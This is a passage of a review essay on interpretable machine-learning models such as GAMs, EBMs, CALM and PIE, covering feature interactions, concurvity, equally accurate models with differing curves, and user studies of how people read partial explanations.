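| With an EBM with pairs, regression | 1 | 5 | 8 |
| With an EBM with pairs, classification | 0 | 7 | 3 |

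On datasets where XGBoost beat the GAM, CALM closed a median of 37% of the gap in regression and 31% in classification. It added about eight curves to the GAM, while the EBM added 14 or 15 heat maps. Allowing three conditions per group raised the regression median to 49%, but roughly doubled the number of interactions a reader has to follow.

Conditions can also represent some interactions that pair terms miss. In a simulation where the signs of two features determined the curve of a third, CALM had an R² of 0.990, compared with 0.711 for the pairwise EBM. When the interaction was a smooth function of two features, the EBM did slightly better, with an R² of 0.972 compared with 0.958 for CALM.

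In the bicycle model, 8 a.m. contributes +246 rentals on a working day and −122 on a day off. But the hour curve doesn't always show the full effect of changing the hour. The effects of temperature and year depend on whether it is later than 6 a.m., so moving from 6 to 7 a.m. also changes their contributions. This adds between 36 and 334 rentals that don't appear in the hour curve. CALM marks such points with a dotted line and an arrow showing the direction of the jump.

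The contributions also depend on a choice that doesn't affect the predictions. Suppose the second drug has separate curves for patients who do and don't take the first. Any difference in height between the two curves depends only on the first drug, so it could equally well be part of the first drug's own curve. For a patient who takes neither drug, the contribution of −0.81 could belong entirely to one drug or entirely to the other. *Interpretability-by-Design* leaves identifiability to future work.

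Methods that look for groups can also miss the rare cases where grouping matters most, because their criteria average over all cases. If 99% of patients take each drug, the interaction share is only 0.5%. CALM's default threshold would leave the interaction out, and one patient in 10,000 would get a predicted harm of −0.98. Checking the largest individual interaction terms would find that patient.

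### Correlated features

Even a model without any interactions can mislead if its features carry the same information. Suppose the outcome is x₁ plus noise, and a second feature x₂ is always equal to x₁. The following models make identical predictions:

- x₁
- 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂
- 3x₁ − 2x₂

Each model's list of contributions is exact. In the third model, two large contributions mostly cancel, and a reader could conclude that x₂ strongly lowers the outcome. If x₂ actually has no effect, only the first list describes the world correctly, but a reader can't tell from the data which list is correct.

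Statisticians call this concurvity. It occurs when some function of one feature equals, or nearly equals, a sum of functions of the others. The features themselves can be uncorrelated. If x₁ is normally distributed with mean 0 and x₂ = |x₁|, their correlation is zero, but a curve for x₁ can still reproduce any effect of x₂. Flexible curves make this easier. *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proves that, under concurvity, an additive model can't identify the separate effects of its inputs, and concludes that putting a deep network and the control variables into one additive model isn't enough.

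Two features that are strongly correlated but not identical have a similar effect. Suppose both features have variance 1, the outcome is x₁ plus noise, and we accept any linear model whose squared error is at most 0.05 above the minimum. The range of acceptable coefficients then depends on the correlation.

| Correlation | Coefficient of x₁ | Coefficient of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.78 to 1.22 | −0.22 to 0.22 |
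| 0.9 | 0.49 to 1.51 | −0.51 to 0.51 |
| 0.99 | −0.59 to 2.59 | −1.59 to 1.59 |

At a correlation of 0.9, x₁ raises the prediction in every acceptable model. At 0.99, even the sign of its effect is uncertain.

Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023), in *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, discourage overlapping contributions during training. They add a penalty to the loss:

λ × average of |Corr(f_i(x_i), f_j(x_j))| over all pairs of features

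The penalty is zero when no two contributions are correlated. In the paper's experiments with two identical features, the penalty led the model to use only one of them, but which one varied from run to run. When the two features had a correlation of 0.9, the model more often used the one that produced the outcome.

On California Housing, Siems and colleagues trained neural additive models from 60 random starting points, with and without the penalty. Without it, the curves for households and population largely cancelled each other. With it, both contributions became small, and the importance of each feature varied less between runs. But for strongly correlated pairs such as latitude and longitude, some runs relied on one feature and some on the other. The penalty reduced the average correlation between contributions from about 0.2 to 0.05, while the typical test error rose from 0.58 to 0.64,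 an increase of about 10%, or just over 20% in squared error.

This is a considerable drawback, and the simpler model isn't necessarily closer to the truth. Suppose the outcome is x₁ + x₂, and the two features have a correlation of 0.9. A model with only 1.9x₁ explains 95% of the variance and has no penalty. A strong penalty would therefore lead to this model being chosen, although it attributes none of the effect to x₂, which contributes half of it. Latitude and longitude may be a real example, since house prices depend on both.

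Zhang and colleagues found another weakness when they applied the penalty to a function of two strongly correlated features and plotted the resulting curves. The contributions became less correlated, but a nonlinear relationship between them remained, so it was still hard to tell what each feature did. The researchers suggest a penalty that also measures nonlinear dependence.

Concurvity doesn't make every curve unreliable. Di Cecco compared four ways of fitting additive models to California Housing and found that their curves agreed closely, even though one used trees and others used smooth neural networks. Siems and colleagues may have found different results because their data included totals per district, such as households and bedrooms, which rise and fall together, while Di Cecco's included average household occupancy. Di Cecco suggests combining a penalty on interactions with one on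 concurvity, but hasn't tested the combination.

### Equally accurate models with different curves

Leo Breiman introduced the term "Rashomon effect" in 2001 for cases where many models fit the same data about equally well. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) quotes his warning that two such models can "give different pictures of nature's mechanism and lead to different conclusions."

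Additive models with nearly equal accuracy can show different effects for the same feature. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, trained nine versions on ten classification datasets, and the average AUC of the four best differed by at most 0.002. On the COMPAS data, three models predicted reoffending with AUCs between 0.742 and 0.745. One, a version of EBM that updates the most useful feature at each step, showed no effect of race, while a spline model showed a strong one. Predicted risk rose steeply with length of stay in the spline model but stayed flat in the third model, which penalises changes in a curve.

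All these curves correctly show what their models compute. The EBM variant concentrates on a few strong features, so it can attribute the effect of race to other features correlated with race. The ordinary EBM updates every feature in turn, and it did show an effect of race. A flat curve for race is therefore weak evidence that a model ignores race, and none of the curves shows how race affects actual reoffending.

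A small difference in average accuracy can also hide a larger one for a minority group. When Chang and colleagues predicted high incomes from census data, the concentrated EBM's loss was 5% higher than the ordinary EBM's overall, but 19% higher for the 271 people whose race the census recorded as "other". On COMPAS, its loss was 0.5% higher overall and 6% higher for Asian defendants, though there were only 31 of them.

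The methods also disagreed about sudden changes. In intensive care data, EBM's curve for a measure of oxygen uptake showed a sharp drop in the risk of death at exactly 332. Doctors often don't take this measurement for healthier patients, and someone had filled in the missing values with the average, 332. So EBM's curve matched the data, but the drop doesn't mean that a value of 332 lowers the risk of death. The spline model couldn't represent the drop and distorted the curve between 300 and 600 instead.

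Chang and colleagues attributed similar dips in the blood pressure curve near 175, 200 and 225 to doctors treating patients more aggressively above those thresholds. Their simulation weakens this explanation. They generated new outcomes from a smooth spline model and retrained the other methods on them. The tree-based models still showed a drop at 175 and a jump at 225, although the true curve had neither. Each method generally recovered the true curves best when it had generated them. High accuracy was a less reliable sign of correct curves for splines than for the other methods, especially when the true curves had jumps.

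### Examining many good models together

A modeller can study the whole set of good models instead of choosing one. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*, define this set as all additive models whose loss, including penalties for complexity, is below a chosen limit. Their curves are staircases, so a list of step heights ω describes each model. For a fixed set of steps, they approximate the good models by an ellipsoid:

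(ω − ω_c)ᵀ Q (ω − ω_c) ≤ 1

Here ω_c is the centre and the matrix Q determines the shape. The acceptable coefficients in the two-feature example form an ellipse of this kind, which becomes long and narrow as the correlation increases.

The ellipsoid gives the smallest and largest importance each feature can have in any good model. Every good model relies on a feature whose smallest value is high, and none relies on a feature whose largest value is low. When the range is wide, a feature's importance in a single model is weak evidence of its importance to the problem as a whole. Zhong and colleagues also use the set to check whether a jump in one curve appears in other good models, and to find a good model that meets an expert's requirements, such as a risk that never falls with age. The result depends on the loss limit, and a looser limit always gives wider ranges.

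These ranges are more informative than SHAP values for a single model. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) points out that such values estimate importance only for that model. A complete set of good PIE models would also have to include models that divide the prediction differently between the curves and the black-box term, but Zhong and colleagues' method covers only additive models.

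Zhang and colleagues recommend showing experts several good models, because the experts may know which features have a causal role. In a simulation with seven features, the outcome depended directly on X₁, X₅ and X₆. A model with these three had a typical error of 0.528. Replacing X₅ with X₃ raised the error to 0.539, an increase about as large as the variation between runs. X₅ was the square of X₃ plus a little noise, so both models can be useful if the equations describe causes. The first shows which features affect the outcome directly, and the second includes X₃, which affects it through X₅. To choose between them, an expert needs to know whether the model should include only direct causes.

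Agreement among good models is not evidence of a cause. *NODE-GAM* (2021) warns that the patterns in NODE-GA2M's curves are associations, and that any causal claim needs a proper causal study. The pneumonia models all showed the same misleading effect of asthma because they were trained on the same kind of records.

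## What people understand from a partly explained prediction

Feature contributions can be exact and still mislead readers about a model, so researchers have to test partial explanations on people. The evidence for PIE comes from a small opinion survey. Studies of other additive models have been stricter, checking readers' answers against what the model computes.

### How students rated PIE

Wang and colleagues surveyed 57 undergraduate and graduate students of analytics-related subjects at one university. Each student rated three models from 1 to 5 on how easy it was to understand and explain the model's prediction. Everyone saw the first two models in the table and one of the other two, chosen at random.

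| Model | Entries to read | Share of the prediction in the black box | Students who rated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 7 features | 7 | none | 57 |
| PIE, 6 features | 7 | 10% | 57 |
| PIE, 6 features | 7 | 40% | about half |
| Linear, 14 features | 14 | none | about half |

Students found PIE with a 10% leftover almost as easy to understand as the short linear model, and easier than the long one. They rated it lower when the leftover was 40%. The main complaint was that an unknown combination of features accounted for too much of the prediction, which made it "vague and not as trustworthy" as the other models. Wang and colleagues describe the differences in ratings as small, and show them in a plot without averages or statistical tests in the text.

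Wang and colleagues conclude that people accept a black-box part as long as they can see where each contribution comes from, and that they tolerate a small leftover better than a long list. The comparison with the long list is only suggestive, because it relies on at most about 30 ratings of the 14-feature model. The complaints about the 40% case are more informative, because they show that students noticed the leftover and considered it a fault in the model. A SHAP list would have divided the same interaction among the features, so students would not have seen a leftover to object to.

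In the abstract of the 2025 journal version, Wang and colleagues write that "human assessments" confirmed that PIE is nearly as interpretable as a linear model. They don't mention a new experiment there, and the conclusion matches the survey's, so they probably mean the same survey.

The survey's conditions were also more favorable than those PIE often produces. It combined a short list with a small leftover, but when Wang and colleagues limited PIE to eight curves, the curves accounted for less than half of what the model explained on six of the eight datasets. The survey measured the leftover differently, as a share of the predicted value, and that share depends on where the scale starts. If a model predicts body temperature, 10% of a typical prediction is 3.7 °C, more than the difference between a normal temperature and a high fever.

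A bigger problem is that a rating of ease doesn't show whether the person understood the model. In the second house model, for example, functional ANOVA's leftover for the big house in the good location is only 6% of the price, so students would probably have found the list easy. But they could conclude from the size contributions that a small house there would cost 150,000 less, when the prediction falls by 200,000. The survey had no question that could reveal this mistake. It also didn't test whether students could spot an error in the model or tell when to distrust a prediction.

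### Doctors reading curves and heat maps

Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020) checked people's answers in *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*. They trained a GA2M to predict death in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive care. Twelve doctors at a German university hospital watched a ten-minute video about such models and then saw eight of this model's plots. Four were single-feature curves and four were heat maps. Half of each kind agreed with medical knowledge and half contradicted it.

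The doctors read individual values off the plots correctly 91% of the time. They also got 83% right when judging 30 yes-or-no statements about the plots, such as whether the risk is lowest at a breathing rate of around 20. Guessing would give 50%, and someone who knew two-thirds of the answers and guessed the rest would average 83%. The median doctor felt "certain" they had understood a plot, and Hegselmann and colleagues warn that doctors may overestimate their understanding. Residents, who answered 78% correctly, were less sure than the others.

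Heat maps were not clearly harder to read than curves. This is some evidence against Koike's claim that practitioners can't make sense of the surfaces in ordinary GA2Ms, although the doctors complained about faint colours without sharp borders and about risks that fluctuated with tiny changes in a feature. Judging whether a plot made medical sense was harder than reading it, and even the team that designed the study often struggled to decide whether a heat map agreed with medical knowledge.

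The doctors also had to say whether they would keep each plot in the model. Their agreement was 0.01, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Hegselmann and colleagues had expected low agreement because the question left room for interpretation. Some doctors kept most plots and planned to treat the predictions with caution, while others kept only plots that matched what they knew. This weakens one of the main arguments for readable models, Caruana and colleagues' proposal that a doctor could delete a dangerous term such as the one for asthma. If doctors disagree this much, the edited model will depend on which doctor the hospital asks.

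The study was small, with twelve doctors and eight plots, and nobody measured whether the review improved the model. Some plots also had to be read together. For example, the model had one curve for a patient's total score on a coma scale and separate curves for its parts, so no single curve showed the full effect.

### Predicting what a model will do

Experts can misunderstand even a complete explanation with only two features. In *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?*, Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues (2024) tested 36 AI researchers and practitioners at JPMorgan. Participants saw a model's coefficients, one input and its output, and then a changed input. They had to say whether the output would rise or fall, and by roughly how much. Half of the models were logistic regressions, and the other half were linear approximations of them. The approximations divide every log-odds coefficient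 by about 5.2, so that contributions add up directly in probability, and cut the result off at 0 and 1.

Participants correctly predicted the direction of the change slightly more often with the linear versions than with the logistic ones. They correctly predicted its size much more often with the linear versions, by 23 to 50 percentage points. With the logistic models, "don't know" was the most common answer and correct answers were the least common, even though the participants build models for a living. They didn't know what kind of model they were looking at, so some might have done better if they had seen the formula.

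Their opinions showed the difference between the models much less clearly than their answers did. Most said that neither kind of model was easier to use, while 13 chose the linear version and one chose the logistic version. If PIE's survey had used these models, it might have found almost no difference between them.

The result matters for PIE because PIE also gives its contributions in log-odds when the outcome is yes or no. This makes the size of the leftover hard to judge, too. A leftover of 10% in a log-odds of 2 and a leftover of 40% in a log-odds of 0.2 each change the probability by about two percentage points. Converting the model to the linear form would help readers, and in Dervovic and colleagues' tests it reduced the AUC by 0.003 at most. But the conversion turns every risk below 7% into 0 and every risk above 93% into 1. For the more flexible models of data from the lender Lending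 Club, this happened to about 80% of predictions.

### Drawing conclusions from the plots

Rosenberger, Schröppel and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Rashomon Effect*, asked 108 people with management experience to play the manager of a bicycle rental company. The researchers trained 92 EBMs on the same five features, and each model explained at least 83% of the variation in rentals. The models differed in how many features and heat maps they included and in how detailed their curves were. Participants rated several of the models for helpfulness. Half then received a model that matched their ratings and half a random one, and everyone wrote five insights for the business.

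Both groups rated their model's usefulness at almost 6, apparently out of 7. But their insights scored an average of only about 1.9 out of 6 for being specific, using the business context and combining several features. Most insights only described the plots, for example that rentals were "busiest on Friday and Saturday". The low scores show that people can be very satisfied with a readable model but learn little from it, even when they read its plots correctly.

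Matching the model to the person made no significant difference to the insights or the ratings. The 53 people in the matched group ended up with 44 different models, which Rosenberger and colleagues take as a sign that people need different things. The count is weak evidence for this, because 53 random picks from 92 models would produce about 40 different ones.

Interactions seem to be especially hard to show. *FINCH* (2025) presents a tool for visualising interactions among several features in a black-box model. All the participants in its user study had a lot of experience with machine learning, and all of them struggled with the view of the interaction effect, though three eventually felt that they understood it. The difficulty may lie in that particular graphic, but it suggests that showing PIE's interaction term as a picture wouldn't automatically explain it.

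Research on explanations added to black-box models after training is also discouraging. According to AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023), popular general-purpose methods did not improve people's performance on the real tasks that had motivated the methods. Rosenberger and colleagues cite two reviews with similar conclusions and one study that found benefits when the explanation suited the user and the task.

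### Is an unexplained part acceptable?

PIE's design assumes that a short list of contributions with a labelled leftover serves people better than a complete list that is too long to read. Rudin's case for readable models in high-stakes decisions implies the opposite. Part of that case doesn't apply to PIE, because its contributions are exact. But her objection still applies to the trees that produce the leftover, because nobody can inspect them and they could contain a harmful pattern like the asthma effect.

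Much of the disagreement is about whether a short, complete model could predict just as well. In a 2026 keynote summarised by INFORMS (2026), Rudin argued that many real problems have many equally accurate models, so people can choose a simple one. If that is true of a given problem, PIE's leftover term leaves part of the prediction unexplained without improving accuracy. PIE's own benchmark includes both situations. On the crime data, an ordinary GAM was about as accurate as PIE, while on the protein data (CASP), PIE did clearly better than the EBM, though better settings might have narrowed the gap.

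The complete models in this argument must also be readable. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes additive models as typically having no more than a few pair terms, far fewer than the EBM software includes by default. Making a model that small can also reduce its accuracy. Hegselmann and colleagues' GA2M reached an AUC of 0.872 with 714 features, which would have been too many to review. The version for the doctors had 34 curves and 34 heat maps, and its AUC was 0.850. A hospital that insists on a complete explanation may therefore have to discard useful information that PIE would keep, though in a form nobody can check.

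*Partially Interpretable Models with Guarantees on Coverage and Accuracy* (Frost, Lipton and Moshkovitz, 2024) proposes a hybrid model as a compromise that avoids giving everyone a partial explanation. Every case first goes to a short list of readable rules. People whom the rules don't cover get no explanation, as in Wang and Lin's earlier design.

None of these studies compares a short list plus a leftover with a complete long list on a task with right answers. PIE's survey shows only that people preferred the short list. To test the formats properly, researchers would show people the same cases in both and ask how the prediction changes when a feature changes. They would also plant errors in the model, some in a curve and some in the trees, and record who notices. I expect PIE's readers would be good at spotting errors in the curves and bad at spotting errors in the trees, where the only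 visible sign would be an odd leftover.

Until someone runs such a test, the stakes and the chance to check the output are a better guide to when a partly explained prediction is acceptable than the size of the unexplained part. In an interview with AIhub, an advocate of simpler models accepts black boxes where mistakes matter little, as in advertising, and where a person can correct the result afterwards, as when software outlines organs in a medical image. Bail and lending decisions meet neither condition. A judge can't tell by looking at a defendant whether the predicted risk is right, and keeping the defendant in jail prevents anyone from finding out later.
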